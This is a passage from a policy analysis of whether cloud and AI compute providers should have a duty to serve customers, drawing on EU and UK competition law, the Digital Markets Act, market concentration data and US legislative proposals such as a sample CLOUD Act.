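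GPUs also differ from software templates because only one customer can use a chip at a time. Once Google had written a template for charging apps, every such app could use it. A court that applied *Android Auto* to a cloud would therefore have to decide whose work should make way for the developer's, unless it instead ordered the provider to quote a price and a realistic date. Setting a date would resemble the reasonable time the Court allowed for writing a template.

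A developer given access on worse terms can use a different precedent. In *Google Shopping* (2024), the Court of Justice held that *Bronner* does not apply when a dominant company grants access but discriminates in favour of its own service. Linklaters explains that the Court saw less interference with freedom of contract because Google had already given access. A hyperscaler might face such a claim if it gave the developer ordinary servers and its own AI division the fast clusters.

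These cases protect competition, so they would rarely help the web forum, the biology start-up or the anonymous customer. Existing customers have a little more protection. In *United Brands* (1978), the Court of Justice held that a dominant banana supplier could not cut off a long-standing distributor whose orders were normal. The supplier had objected to the distributor helping to advertise a competing brand. A forum that had rented servers from a dominant provider for years could cite the case, but the provider would answer that it had acted because of the forum's content, not to punish disloyalty.

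National law can go further. German competition law protects a business that depends on a supplier and cannot reasonably switch, even if the supplier is not dominant. The supplier may not unfairly hinder such a business or treat it differently from similar businesses without good reason. This might help the biology start-up if it had already built its systems around one cloud, but not if it were a new applicant with other providers to choose from.

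### A safety reason from a dominant company

EU courts have been sceptical when a dominant company says it excluded a competitor for safety reasons. Hilti, which made nail guns, tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails and argued that those nails were dangerous. In *Hilti v. Commission* (1991), an EU court ruled that it was not a dominant company's task to act on its own initiative against products it considered unsafe. Britain had product safety laws and authorities to enforce them, and Hilti had never asked those authorities to rule on the nails.

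*Hilti* would be a serious obstacle for a dominant hyperscaler that refused to serve a rival developer because it thought the developer's models were dangerous. *Android Auto* would not clearly justify the refusal, since the security reason in that case concerned the platform and its use, not what someone might later do with a finished model. The hyperscaler's best argument would be that no authority was equipped to judge the danger in time. Its legal position would be much safer if a law required the refusal or an authority had asked for it.

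### The Digital Markets Act and the cloud

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), passed in 2022, imposes fixed duties on companies that the Commission designates as gatekeepers, so nobody has to prove dominance or abuse in each case. The Act covers listed types of service, including cloud computing. To be designated, a company must have a significant impact on the EU market and an entrenched position, and its service must be an important gateway through which businesses reach end users.

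The Commission normally presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Cloud services fall short of these thresholds because someone who visits a website hosted on AWS does not count as an AWS user. The Commission may still designate such a service after a market investigation, but it must prove each condition from other evidence. It has done this only once before, for the iPad's operating system, which had far more business users than the threshold.

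The Commission opened investigations into AWS and Azure in November 2025. On June 25, 2026, it reached the preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Commission's reasons: they are the two largest cloud services in the EU, their many long-standing customers find switching costly, and they keep much of the new demand for AI computing within their own ecosystems. AWS replied that the EU already regulates the cloud through its Data Act, and that more rules could deter investment.

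The Commission was due to decide in November but had still not announced a designation on December 6, 2026. Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, writes that Reuters had reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the Commission would name both services. After a designation, Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide sales, or 20% for repeat offences.

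The most detailed case against designation is *Clouded Judgment* (2026), from the International Center for Law and Economics, a US research group that often opposes new regulation of technology companies. *Clouded Judgment* accepts that cloud services are eligible for designation but argues that the Commission is confusing size with control of a gateway. On this view, an app store stands between a business and its customers, whereas a cloud is something the business buys to make its product, like electricity or payroll software.

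This objection has some force, because the DMA is modelled on platforms that connect separate groups of users. But the legislators put cloud computing on the list, and the Act's preamble refers to services that can "affect" end users, which does not require direct contact. Supporters of a duty to serve could also argue that ICLE's comparison with electricity supports their side, since electricity companies have special duties because so many businesses need what they sell.

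ICLE also disputes that the two services are entrenched. It cites falling quality-adjusted prices, shifting market shares, and the many customers who use several providers. It acknowledges that customers who use several clouds often run different programs on each, and that moving an established program can still be expensive. It thinks the Commission has relied on the two companies' combined market share even though each service must qualify separately, and has not explained why it left out Google Cloud. Any prediction that AI will further entrench the two services would also need evidence. The EU's General Court annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace partly because the Commission's treatment of a change in the facts was "vague and hypothetical".

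### Would the gatekeeper duties limit refusals?

Article 6(12) of the Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to offer business users fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory general conditions of access to their app stores, search engines and social networks. The duty covers only those services, so designating AWS and Azure under the Act would not extend it to cloud compute.

Other duties would apply to the cloud but would affect few refusals:

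| DMA duty | Does it cover cloud services? | Effect on a refusal or termination |
|---|---|---|
| Fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory access, Article 6(12) | No | None |
| No disproportionate conditions for ending the service, Article 6(13) | Yes | Mainly helps customers who want to leave |
| No forced sign-up to another designated service, Article 5(8) | Yes | AWS could not refuse a retailer for declining to sell on Amazon's marketplace |
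| Freedom to complain to authorities, Article 5(6) | Yes | Would probably bar a provider from cutting off a customer for complaining |
| No use of business customers' private data to compete with them, Article 6(2) | Yes | None, but protects a rival developer once it is a customer |
| Data portability and access, Articles 6(9) and 6(10) | Yes | Makes it easier to leave or use several clouds |
| No favouring of the gatekeeper's own products in rankings, Article 6(5) | No | None |
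| Interoperability, Articles 6(7) and 7 | No; operating systems, virtual assistants and messaging services only | None |

The Act's general ban on favouring covers ranking, which it defines by reference to services such as marketplaces, social networks and search engines. The ban would not stop a hyperscaler from giving its own AI division the best GPUs. Press accounts make gatekeepers' duties sound broader. Stan, for example, writes that gatekeepers may not favour their own products and must work with rival services.

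The wording of Article 6(13) could cover a provider that closes a customer's account. But recital 63, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the Act, describes only customers who want to leave, and says that closing an account should be no more complicated than opening one. A customer cut off by AWS could argue for the broader reading, but the recital would weaken that argument.

Article 5(8) would not stop a provider from renting GPUs only to customers who also bought access to its AI models, because AI models are not on the Act's list of services. Ordinary competition law on tying might stop this.

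The Commission could extend the fair-access duty to the cloud without a new statute. Under Article 12, it can investigate and then apply a duty that now covers only some listed services to others, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. When it opened the AWS and Azure cases, it also began investigating whether the existing duties suit cloud services. ICLE expects the investigation's report around May 2027 and calls the sequence backward, because the Commission would designate the companies before it knows whether the resulting duties fit. The objection is reasonable, because few of the duties in the table would change how a cloud provider treats applicants.

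Extending Article 6(12) would still not create a duty to serve. Under Recital 62, the obligation "should not establish an access right", and the named services keep their ability to act against illegal and unwanted content. A provider would have to publish fair general conditions and apply them without discrimination, which could help the rival developer. The other applicants would gain little if those conditions excluded anonymous customers or risky biological research for good reasons.

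### Rules for leaving and for losing an account

The EU's Data Act applies to nearly all cloud providers, whether or not they are gatekeepers. It requires them to remove obstacles to switching and, from January 12, 2027, bans switching charges, including data transfer fees. But a customer cut off by its provider still has to find another one willing to accept it.

The Digital Services Act, also passed in 2022, gives the web forum more protection. It classes cloud hosting as a hosting service, so a host that suspends or closes an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms must give the customer specific reasons. The host must also apply its terms objectively and proportionately, with regard to freedom of expression and other fundamental rights. These rules protect existing customers but do not oblige a host to accept new ones. Ordinary cloud hosts do not have to offer the internal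 appeal procedure that the law requires of social networks.

### The UK inquiry

In 2023 Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, referred the cloud market to the Competition and Markets Authority, whose inquiry group reported in July 2025. According to ICLE, the group found that AWS and Microsoft each had significant market power, and that obstacles to switching and Microsoft's software licensing practices harmed competition. ICLE calls these findings the strongest counterargument to its own view of the market.

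The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board prioritise investigating whether both companies had "strategic market status", the UK's nearest equivalent to gatekeeper status. In March 2026 the board instead accepted voluntary commitments on data transfer fees and interoperability. The CMA cannot enforce these commitments, but the board said it would review progress after six months. It also opened a strategic market status investigation into Microsoft's business software and did not rule out a later one into cloud services.

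The inquiry examined what happens to customers after they choose a provider. Ofcom had found strong competition for new customers, so it had little reason to ask whether providers were turning people away. Its evidence came from a time before the most recent growth in demand for AI chips, when a developer was less likely to find every large provider full.

Strategic market status could have brought Britain closer to an access rule than the DMA would bring the EU. The CMA can require a company with that status to trade on fair and reasonable terms and not to discriminate between users. It cannot impose these requirements on a cloud business until it designates that business.

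## Is the cloud market enough like a utility to justify a duty to serve?

Existing law in the US and Europe gives little help to customers whom cloud providers refuse, so supporters of a duty to serve have to persuade legislators that the cloud resembles industries that already have one. They point to five features: the service is essential, large providers have lower costs, there are few suppliers, switching is hard, and providers compete with their own customers. Most of the evidence for these features concerns what customers pay, and much less concerns whether providers will accept them.

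### An essential input

In *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Ramzanali compares cloud compute to electricity because both are essential, standardised services that a company produces at a distant site and delivers over a network. In October 2025, human errors disrupted both AWS and Azure, which showed how widely people depend on the cloud, including many who had never chosen a provider. The AWS failure took down WhatsApp, Signal and Reddit and kept some people out of their bank accounts, and the Azure failure took down the websites of Alaska Airlines and Costco.

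An outage shows that customers depend on their current provider, but not that a customer Amazon turned away would have nowhere else to go. A household refused by its electricity company usually has no second set of wires to connect to, while a refused website can rent from another cloud or buy its own servers. Owning servers usually costs more, although Ramzanali notes that some investors have begun discussing moving software companies back to their own machines because cloud bills reduce the companies' value.

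AI developers cannot work without specialised chips, but they do not have to rent them from a hyperscaler. According to *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (Meyers and Bourreau, 2025), a developer can build its own data centre, as Meta has done, or put its own equipment in someone else's building. It can also rent from a specialised provider or apply for time on a public supercomputer. But few developers can afford to build, and public supercomputers usually grant access for a fixed period, which suits training a model but not answering users' requests every day. A small developer with a finished product therefore needs to rent from a hyperscaler or a specialised provider.

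### Economies of scale and natural monopoly

The classic economic argument for utility regulation is natural monopoly, where one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose a town of 10,000 homes has water pipes that cost $10 million a year, and each home adds $100 a year for pumping and treatment. One company can supply the town for $1,100 a home. If two companies each lay pipes along every street and split the customers, the cost rises to $2,100. Avoiding that extra cost is the usual reason for giving a utility a monopoly territory that comes with a duty to serve.

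Cloud companies have high fixed costs too. The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), the final decision of the UK inquiry, found that data centres, networks and servers require large investments, most of which a company cannot recover if it leaves the market, and that larger providers have lower average costs.

An industry with high fixed costs is not always a natural monopoly. Suppose that running a cloud costs $1 billion a year whatever its size, and that each GPU adds $10,000. A newcomer with 100,000 GPUs would pay $20,000 per GPU, while a company with 2 million would pay $10,500, so the newcomer would struggle. Yet a market that needed 10 million GPUs could support five companies of the larger size, and merging them would lower the cost per GPU only from $10,500 to $10,100.

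The cloud market is growing fast enough to make room for several large companies. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twice the level of two years earlier. The cloud therefore looks more like an industry where a few big firms can each reach an efficient size than like a water company.

Supporters can answer that a few big firms may still overcharge. The CMA found that AWS and Microsoft had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, and it expected their leading positions to last. A duty to serve also doesn't legally require a monopoly, since many carriers and utilities have had competitors. But without a natural monopoly, a legislature needs some other reason to think that customers who are refused service will lack alternatives.

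### How concentrated is the market?

Ramzanali puts the three hyperscalers' combined share at 66%, compared with 35% for the three largest US banks, 68% for the three largest fixed broadband companies and 63% for the three largest passenger airlines. The comparison mixes a worldwide figure for the cloud with national figures for the others. It is also little help in deciding whether cloud companies should have a duty to serve, because the law treats the other three industries so differently from one another. Airlines are common carriers, broadband companies are not, and banks have no general federal duty to open an account for everyone who asks.

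Competition authorities use a more precise measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. Under US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. The worldwide shares below all come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. The first row is from its *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), the second from its release on the following quarter, and the others from CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) and Haranas.

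| Quarter | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Sum of the three squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410 |
| Q4 2025 | 28% | 21% | 14% | 784 + 441 + 196 = 1,421 |
| Q2 2026 | 28% | 20% | 15% | 784 + 400 + 225 = 1,409 |
| Q3 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 676 + 361 + 256 = 1,293 |

Smaller companies hardly change the result. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each in the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX had 3%, and no other company had more than 2%. Together the smaller companies add about 70 points to the index, which stays well below 1,800.

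Supporters of regulation think such averages understate how dependent customers are. A worldwide total includes Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies that many Western customers would not consider. It also combines products that cannot replace one another. The CMA looked only at the UK and the European Economic Area and separated IaaS from PaaS. It put AWS and Microsoft at 30–40% each of IaaS in 2024, and Google at 5–10%. Even at the bottom of those ranges, the squares of the three shares sum to 900 + 900 + 25 = 1,825, so the IaaS market in that region was highly concentrated by the US standard.

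Averages can also hide a lack of choice for individual customers. A household with one broadband company on its street faces a monopoly even if the country has dozens of companies. A business that has built its systems around one cloud provider's database is in a similar position.

General cloud market shares are even less informative about AI compute. The CMA found that ordinary servers cannot replace the specialised servers used by a small number of customers, mainly AI developers. Meyers and Bourreau report that the hyperscalers win almost all new AI projects in the public cloud, a higher proportion than their share of cloud business overall. But they also list the providers used by 13 AI developers. Eight used more than one provider, and two, EleutherAI and Mosaic ML, used no hyperscaler. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported Meyers and Bourreau's project, though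 the list comes mostly from the CMA.

### New suppliers of AI compute

Opponents of utility treatment can point to companies that barely existed as cloud providers a few years ago. CoreWeave's quarterly cloud revenue grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in two years, according to Synergy Research Group. ICLE puts the specialised AI clouds at about 5% of the worldwide market in early 2026. By the third quarter SpaceX, which had acquired the AI developer xAI, ranked sixth among all cloud providers. Meyers and Bourreau suggest that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has given some newcomers investment and early access to new chips because it does not want to depend on a few huge buyers. Utilities do not usually face competition like this, and a regulator that treated the market as settled could discourage new entrants.

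Some of these new entrants do not give a refused customer an alternative. Anthropic now ranks among the ten largest companies in Synergy's figures, but it rents computing power from the hyperscalers. Snowflake and Databricks, data companies in the top 20, also run their services on the hyperscalers' clouds. Other new capacity is already committed. CoreWeave's customers include Microsoft and Google's parent company, and Ramzanali cites a report that Stargate, a very large data centre venture, would serve only OpenAI. Haranas quotes Synergy's chief analyst, who expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

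New suppliers have therefore expanded choice more for companies that can sign large contracts than for small developers. Even so, these suppliers weaken any claim that three companies decide who can build AI.

### How hard is it to leave?

Switching costs are the best evidence of dependence on individual providers. Fewer than 1% of UK customers change cloud provider in a year, according to the CMA. Large customers often use several providers but tend to spend most of their money with one. Providers charge customers egress fees for moving data out. Customers may also have to rewrite software and retrain staff, because each provider's tools work differently.

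A low switching rate could also mean that customers are satisfied, and ICLE argues that the obstacles are shrinking. In 2024 the three hyperscalers dropped or sharply cut egress fees for customers who leave altogether. A 2026 survey of 753 people who make cloud decisions found that 83% run workloads on AWS and 79% on Azure, so at least 62% use both. ICLE also argues that providers have to keep prices and quality attractive because existing customers can place their next project elsewhere. That option protects a growing business better than one with a single large application it cannot easily move.

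Lock-in may be weaker for AI training, because a developer can usually take its model to another provider once training ends. But if the provider cuts it off halfway through, the developer has to find another cluster at once and may have to adapt its software to different chips.

Switching costs make a refusal of service worse only for existing customers, because a first-time applicant has nothing to move. High switching costs also give providers a reason to accept more applicants, since they can expect each one to stay and pay for years. They are therefore a much better argument for limits on cutting off existing customers, such as a notice period long enough to move, than for a duty to accept new ones.

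### Competing with customers

All three hyperscalers sell AI models or applications and have invested in outside AI developers. Ramzanali cites a Federal Trade Commission report from January 2025 as evidence that these ties affect how hyperscalers treat customers. Hyperscalers gave better prices to business partners, especially AI developers they had invested in. One hyperscaler gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips in order to supply a large AI partner.

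Meyers and Bourreau think hyperscalers have so far helped competition in AI on balance. Their money and computing power helped new developers start, and few of their partnerships with developers are exclusive. OpenAI, for example, agreed to an $11.9 billion deal with CoreWeave despite its close relationship with Microsoft. But OpenAI is unusually powerful, and a start-up that loses its place in the queue may not find an equivalent deal. Some developers avoid buying from a competitor by choosing Oracle, which does not sell leading AI models of its own.

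A cloud provider that owns other businesses has a clear motive to refuse customers that compete with them, but owning those businesses doesn't make it a utility. An electricity company would be a utility even if it owned nothing else. The conflict of interest supports a rule that protects a rival AI developer, such as a nondiscrimination rule or structural separation, but it gives little reason to make a provider accept a web forum that doesn't compete with it.

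### Does the cloud suit common carriage?

Yoo's conditions for common carriage, such as a standard product and a finished network, fit water, gas, electricity and ordinary telephone calls, which are simple services that change slowly. Large GPU clusters meet hardly any of these conditions, and each one they don't meet makes them harder to regulate.

A regulator enforcing equal treatment must first decide whether two customers are buying the same thing. This is easy for a telephone call but hard for GPUs, since two rentals can differ in chip generation, networking speed, location and length of contract. If the regulator also caps the price, the provider can respond by reducing quality. Yoo cites studies of price caps on basic cable television in the United States. The caps lowered the nominal price, but cable companies changed the number and quality of channels so much that the price adjusted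 for quality rose.

Ramzanali replies that IaaS and PaaS are the most standardised parts of the cloud. That is plausible for basic storage and ordinary servers. But supporters also say that customers are locked in because every provider's products work differently. The more a product differs between providers, the less it resembles electricity. The two claims are most compatible for stored data, where the service is standard but moving very large amounts of data is slow and expensive.

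Complicated connections give a reluctant company many ways to obstruct a customer. When the FCC made AT&T connect competing long-distance companies to its local network, those companies complained that AT&T was slow to connect new subscribers and that their callers had to dial extra digits. A hyperscaler under a duty to serve could likewise accept a rival developer and then give it slow technical support or a poorly connected cluster.

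Changing technology and demand make prices hard to set. A regulator can base a price on what the provider paid for its equipment or on what equivalent equipment would cost today. These two figures are often close for water pipes but can differ widely within a few years for GPUs. The regulator must also predict sales. If it lets a company collect $3 billion and expects it to rent out 1 billion GPU hours, it will set the price at $3 an hour. If the company then rents out 2 billion hours, it will collect $6 billion. Errors of this size are realistic, since Google Cloud's revenue grew by 103% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

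Yoo's argument about unfinished networks is the most serious one for AI compute. Courts have worried that forced sharing discourages investment, and the argument extends that worry to price caps, since high prices encourage companies to build. Meyers and Bourreau cite an estimate that cloud providers would invest about $250 billion in AI in 2025. Even a modest reduction in building could leave fewer GPUs for customers, including those the duty was meant to help.

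These objections are strong against full utility pricing but weaker against a duty to accept customers for standard servers at a price the provider chooses and publishes. Courts imposed a duty to serve on telephone companies when the business was barely a decade old, which suggests that such a duty can be imposed before a network is finished.

Yoo would answer that equal treatment without price control does not stop a company from shutting out competitors. Suppose a hyperscaler doubles its GPU price from $3 an hour to $6 for everyone, including its own AI division. The parent company gets its division's extra spending back as cloud revenue, while a rival developer pays twice as much. The tactic works only if the hyperscaler can do without its other customers, or if they have no cheaper alternative. It would usually fail for ordinary servers, which hospitals and shops can rent elsewhere, but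 it is more likely to succeed for large training clusters, because most of their buyers are AI developers.

### Refusal is a different problem from price

A company with market power gains by overcharging almost all its customers, but it loses revenue each time it turns away one who can pay. The CMA therefore used overcharging to illustrate the possible harm, calculating that UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if cloud prices were 5% above the competitive level. A provider needs another motive to refuse a customer, such as protecting its own products, avoiding bad publicity or preventing harm.

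When a provider refuses for one of these other reasons, the customer's prospects depend on whether any suitable competitor will accept it, which cannot be determined from market shares. Suppose ten providers each have an even chance of refusing a controversial web forum. If they decide independently, all ten will refuse only about one such forum in a thousand. If they all respond to the same public outcry, they could all refuse the forum at once, even in a market with a very low concentration index.

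The best argument for a duty to serve that covers the forum is therefore that hosting is essential and that providers may refuse the same people for the same reasons. This argument requires evidence that lawful customers have tried several suitable providers and been refused by all of them, but it does not require a monopoly.

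## What do the current proposals require?

Some proposals would treat the cloud as a utility with access for "all comers", but they leave the details to lawmakers. The most detailed proposal, a sample bill by Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, would ban discrimination between similar customers but would not require cloud companies to serve everyone.

### Proposals for open access

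Narechania and Sitaraman begin with structural separation, which would bar cloud companies from owning AI models and applications. The aim is for these companies to sell computing power to everyone as a commodity, like electricity. A separated provider would have no AI business to favour, but it could still pick its customers or charge some of them prohibitive prices. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore also suggest requiring cloud companies to serve all comers and charge uniform, public prices.

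They think separation is easier to enforce than equal treatment. An official only has to check whether a company owns a forbidden business. To enforce equal treatment, the official must compare how a provider served many customers, or wait for complaints from businesses that may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. However, separation would mainly help the rival AI developer, and the web forum would still need a rule requiring equal treatment.

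*Engineering the Cloud Commons*, published in May 2025 by the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, also calls for access for all comers on "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms". A dedicated regulator would enforce this, audit providers, stress-test their systems and make them report their environmental effects. The dominant technology companies would have to sell their cloud businesses.

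Nie and colleagues would rely on state utility commissions. Utility law usually imposes a duty to serve, with exceptions such as non-payment. But cloud companies, unlike most utilities, do not serve a set territory. A forum in Ohio can rent servers in Oregon for readers in Texas, so lawmakers would have to decide which state's commission hears its complaint if it is refused service. Otherwise, two commissions could reach opposite decisions about the same refusal.

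### Whom would the sample bill cover?

Ramzanali drafted his bill, the Competitive and Secure CLOUD Act, partly to answer people who think legislators cannot write workable rules for such fast-moving technology. Its full title includes the words "Utility-style Data centers".

The bill covers any company that offers IaaS or PaaS, whatever its size. It also covers anyone who owns or controls such a company or has a "beneficial interest" in it, which means access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. The bill would therefore cover Amazon as well as AWS, and it might cover an investor with a seat on a neocloud's board.

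Ramzanali considers a size threshold unnecessary because few small businesses sell cloud services and newcomers should meet the same standards. Omitting the threshold is reasonable for a rule that makes companies publish their prices, which costs little, but harder to defend for structural separation, which could break up a newcomer before it had any market power.

Ramzanali accepts that the bill's exemption for private clouds would let Meta, for example, keep building data centres for its own AI models. A critic could add that if other companies had to choose between owning AI models and renting out GPUs, they might use the exemption to keep their models and all their GPUs for themselves, leaving fewer GPUs for everyone else.

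### Separating the cloud from AI

Under section 101, a covered provider would have 12 months to give up any business that develops, sells or uses an AI model, an AI application or software as a service. It could keep AI tools that only improve its own operations. It could not share directors, employees or contractors with the businesses it gave up.

This would affect more than the three main hyperscalers. SpaceX rents out computing power and sells the Grok models, so it would have to choose between them. Oracle would have to part with its business software. The hyperscalers could still design their own AI chips, however. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that there may be good reasons to let one company both design chips and run a cloud.

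The ban on owning a business that "utilizes" AI is especially broad. Amazon's online shop uses AI to recommend products, so it would probably have to separate from AWS even if Amazon sold all its AI models. Ramzanali seems to want that result, since his example of a separated company is an AWS that shares no staff or directors with Amazon.

The bill would also affect investments in AI developers. According to Ramzanali, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft nearly $14 billion in OpenAI by 2025. A provider could probably keep a passive shareholding, but not one that gave it confidential information or influence over strategy.

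Ramzanali argues that separation need not cost shareholders anything, because they would exchange one asset for another. They might gain, since investors often value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts, and an independent cloud company could win customers who avoid buying from a competitor. AI developers could lose more than shareholders would, because separation would remove some of the hyperscaler support that Meyers and Bourreau found helped new developers start, and the bill does not replace that support.

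### Equal treatment for "similarly situated users"

Section 102 of Ramzanali's bill requires providers to treat customers equally but not to serve every customer. It forbids a provider to discriminate among "similarly situated users" in access, price or quality of service, including by favouring customers it owns, invests in or partners with. A provider could still turn away a whole class of customers if it did so consistently.

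Ramzanali would limit such a law's protection to customers seeking "lawful and reasonable use", but the bill contains no such limit. The closest provision is section 302, under which nothing in the Act limits "the application of any law". Sanctions and criminal law would therefore still apply, but a provider could not use section 302 to refuse a lawful customer because it considered the intended use unreasonable or dangerous.

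Section 102 does not mention reasonableness either. The Communications Act bans only "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination, so a telephone company can defend treating two customers differently by giving a good reason. Under section 102, a cloud provider would have to argue that the two customers were not "similarly situated," which the bill does not define.

Suppose a hyperscaler rents GPUs to a large drug company for protein design but refuses to rent them to a biology start-up. The start-up would argue that it wants the same GPUs for the same kind of model. The hyperscaler would reply that the drug company has a security team and a long safety record. If a court compared only the services requested, the start-up would win. The hyperscaler could avoid such disputes by refusing all protein design customers, so a rule meant to widen access could lead to broader refusals.

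Section 302 could also weaken the web forum's protection. It says the new Act would not limit any other law, so a provider that dropped the forum could argue that it is still protected by section 230 of the Communications Act. Ramzanali describes section 302 as a standard provision and may not have intended this effect.

Yoo's objection to common carriage applies here too, because GPU rentals differ so much that it is hard to decide whether two customers are buying the same thing. Structural separation would reduce disputes about providers favouring their own AI businesses, but not disputes about forums or risky research.

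### Discounts, scarce chips and published policies

Section 102 also bans practices that Ramzanali thinks lock customers in or favour some over others. A provider could not offer volume discounts, free cloud credits or trials. It also could not bundle the cloud with unrelated products, charge customers for moving data out, use private information about them for other business purposes, or favour affiliated companies when chips are scarce.

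The ban on volume discounts could give providers a reason to turn small customers away. Suppose each customer costs a provider $50,000 a year in sales and support, plus $2 for each GPU hour. A customer who rents a million hours a year costs $2.05 an hour to serve, and one who rents 50,000 hours costs $3. If these are the only two customers, a single price of about $2.10 an hour covers the provider's total costs, but the provider loses about $45,000 a year on the smaller one. It could avoid that loss by setting a minimum order. A flat account fee would also solve the problem, unless a court treated it as a disguised volume discount.

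The ban on credits would also hurt some of the start-ups that the bill is meant to help, because new companies often build their first products on free credits. Ramzanali worries that credits tie a company to one provider before it has compared the alternatives, but the bill already addresses this by banning data transfer fees and requiring providers to make their services work together. Capping the size of credits might reduce lock-in while still helping start-ups.

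A provider would also have to publish its policies on denying service, all its prices, and its rules for deciding which customers get priority. It would not have to give a refused customer reasons, notice or a chance to appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act does require hosts to tell existing customers why they were suspended.

Published policies could still help a refused customer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as deception, so a provider that ignored its own policy would take a legal risk. Critics could reply that detailed policies show dangerous customers how to avoid attention. Publishing every price could also help a few large providers match each other's prices instead of competing.

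### Identity checks and enforcement

Section 203 would require the Commerce Department to complete a know-your-customer rule that it proposed in January 2024, under which IaaS providers would verify the identity of foreign customers. The bill would remove the rule's requirement to report the training of large AI models. According to Ramzanali, civil society groups had objected that this requirement did not address proven risks and would be hard to administer.

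The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general would enforce the bill, which would create no new regulator. Injured customers could sue for three times their losses plus legal fees. A customer in danger of irreparable loss could ask a court for a preliminary injunction, which might restore its service within days or weeks, whereas most antitrust suits take much longer.

Triple damages would discourage providers from shutting out competitors, but also from refusing customers for safety reasons. A provider could owe the biology start-up a large sum for wrongly refusing it, but would face no penalty under this bill for wrongly accepting it, even if someone later misused the model.

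Companies controlled by a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia, could not sue under the bill. Section 102 would still protect them as customers, so the FTC could in principle act on their behalf unless another law barred the provider from serving them.

### Extending neutrality to AI models

Ramzanali and Rajan would apply a similar rule to companies that sell access to AI models. Their sample text borrows from the Communications Act and bans only "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers. The ban covers access, price, speed, usage limits, and which versions of a model a customer may use. Providers could sell different levels of service at different prices, but they could not discriminate among customers who bought the same level, according to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*.

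Because this rule bans only unreasonable discrimination, it leaves more room for safety decisions than section 102 of the cloud bill. A provider would treat customers alike if its model declined all requests for help with pathogens. If it let only vetted laboratories use a model with advanced biological abilities, it could defend the difference in treatment as reasonable.

Ramzanali and Rajan's text also lists exceptions. A provider would not have to serve companies controlled by foreign adversaries, or anyone whom the federal government has sanctioned or identified as a security risk. Another exception is meant to cover fraud, illegal activity and security incidents, but it is drafted incorrectly. The list begins by stating that nothing in the section shall "require" a provider to do what follows, and one of the items is to protect against malicious activity. Read literally, the text excuses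 providers from giving that protection, when it should allow them to give it. A legislature could easily correct the wording.

Even with the correction, the exception might not cover a customer who has done nothing illegal or malicious but whose work could be dangerous if other people obtained it. The provider would have to argue that refusing such a customer was reasonable.

Ramzanali and Rajan also define "foundation model" too broadly. They are concerned with large models trained on broad data, but their definition would cover almost any machine learning system offered to others, including a spam filter.

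Critics of the neutrality rule argue that no developer can exploit customers for long when a competitor may soon release a better model. Ramzanali and Rajan cite figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that put Anthropic at 40% of spending on model access in 2025, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. The squares of these shares add up to 2,770, above the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. But OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023, which supports the critics' view that leads are temporary.

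Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short monopolies can still do lasting damage, because small leads compound quickly when technology changes fast, and the first company can gain durable control of the market. However, OpenAI's early lead did not give it such control. Some applications let users choose among several models, which makes any one provider easier to replace.

Ramzanali and Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC when it adopted its 2015 net neutrality rules, take a similar approach in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026). They would ban unjust discrimination in price, speed and quality, and would stop providers from cutting off a customer "because it competes in other areas". Because the second ban depends on the provider's motive, it would still allow most safety refusals, but a refused competitor would have to prove that motive.

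Some calls for utility status begin with safety. Matt Huber and Holly Buck's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (Jacobin, 2025) opens with OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Ramzanali and Rajan quote Huber and Buck as suggesting that large AI systems could be "forced to provide reasonable rates and access". A law that addressed both safety and access would need to specify when the danger of a use outweighs the right of access.

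In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman asks which layers of the AI supply chain need regulation and which tools suit each one. He stresses that utility law was never a single set of rules, and that its goals include building infrastructure, preventing unfair treatment of businesses and giving everyone access. These goals can help in choosing between the proposals. If the problem is that hyperscalers favour their own models, separation or a nondiscrimination rule addresses it directly. A duty to serve makes more sense if the goal is to guarantee everyone access to basic hosting.

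| Proposal | Layer | Duty | Exceptions | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narechania and Sitaraman | Cloud, with similar rules possible for chips, data and models | Serve all comers at uniform public prices; separate the cloud from AI models and applications | Limited | Regulators |
| Open Markets Institute | Cloud | Serve all comers on fair terms; dominant companies sell their cloud businesses | None in the main recommendations | A dedicated regulator |
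| Nie and colleagues | Cloud | Public utility status | Those in utility law | State utility commissions |
| Ramzanali | IaaS and PaaS | Treat similarly situated users equally; separate the cloud from AI and software | None in section 102, but other laws still apply | FTC, Justice Department, state attorneys general, injured customers |
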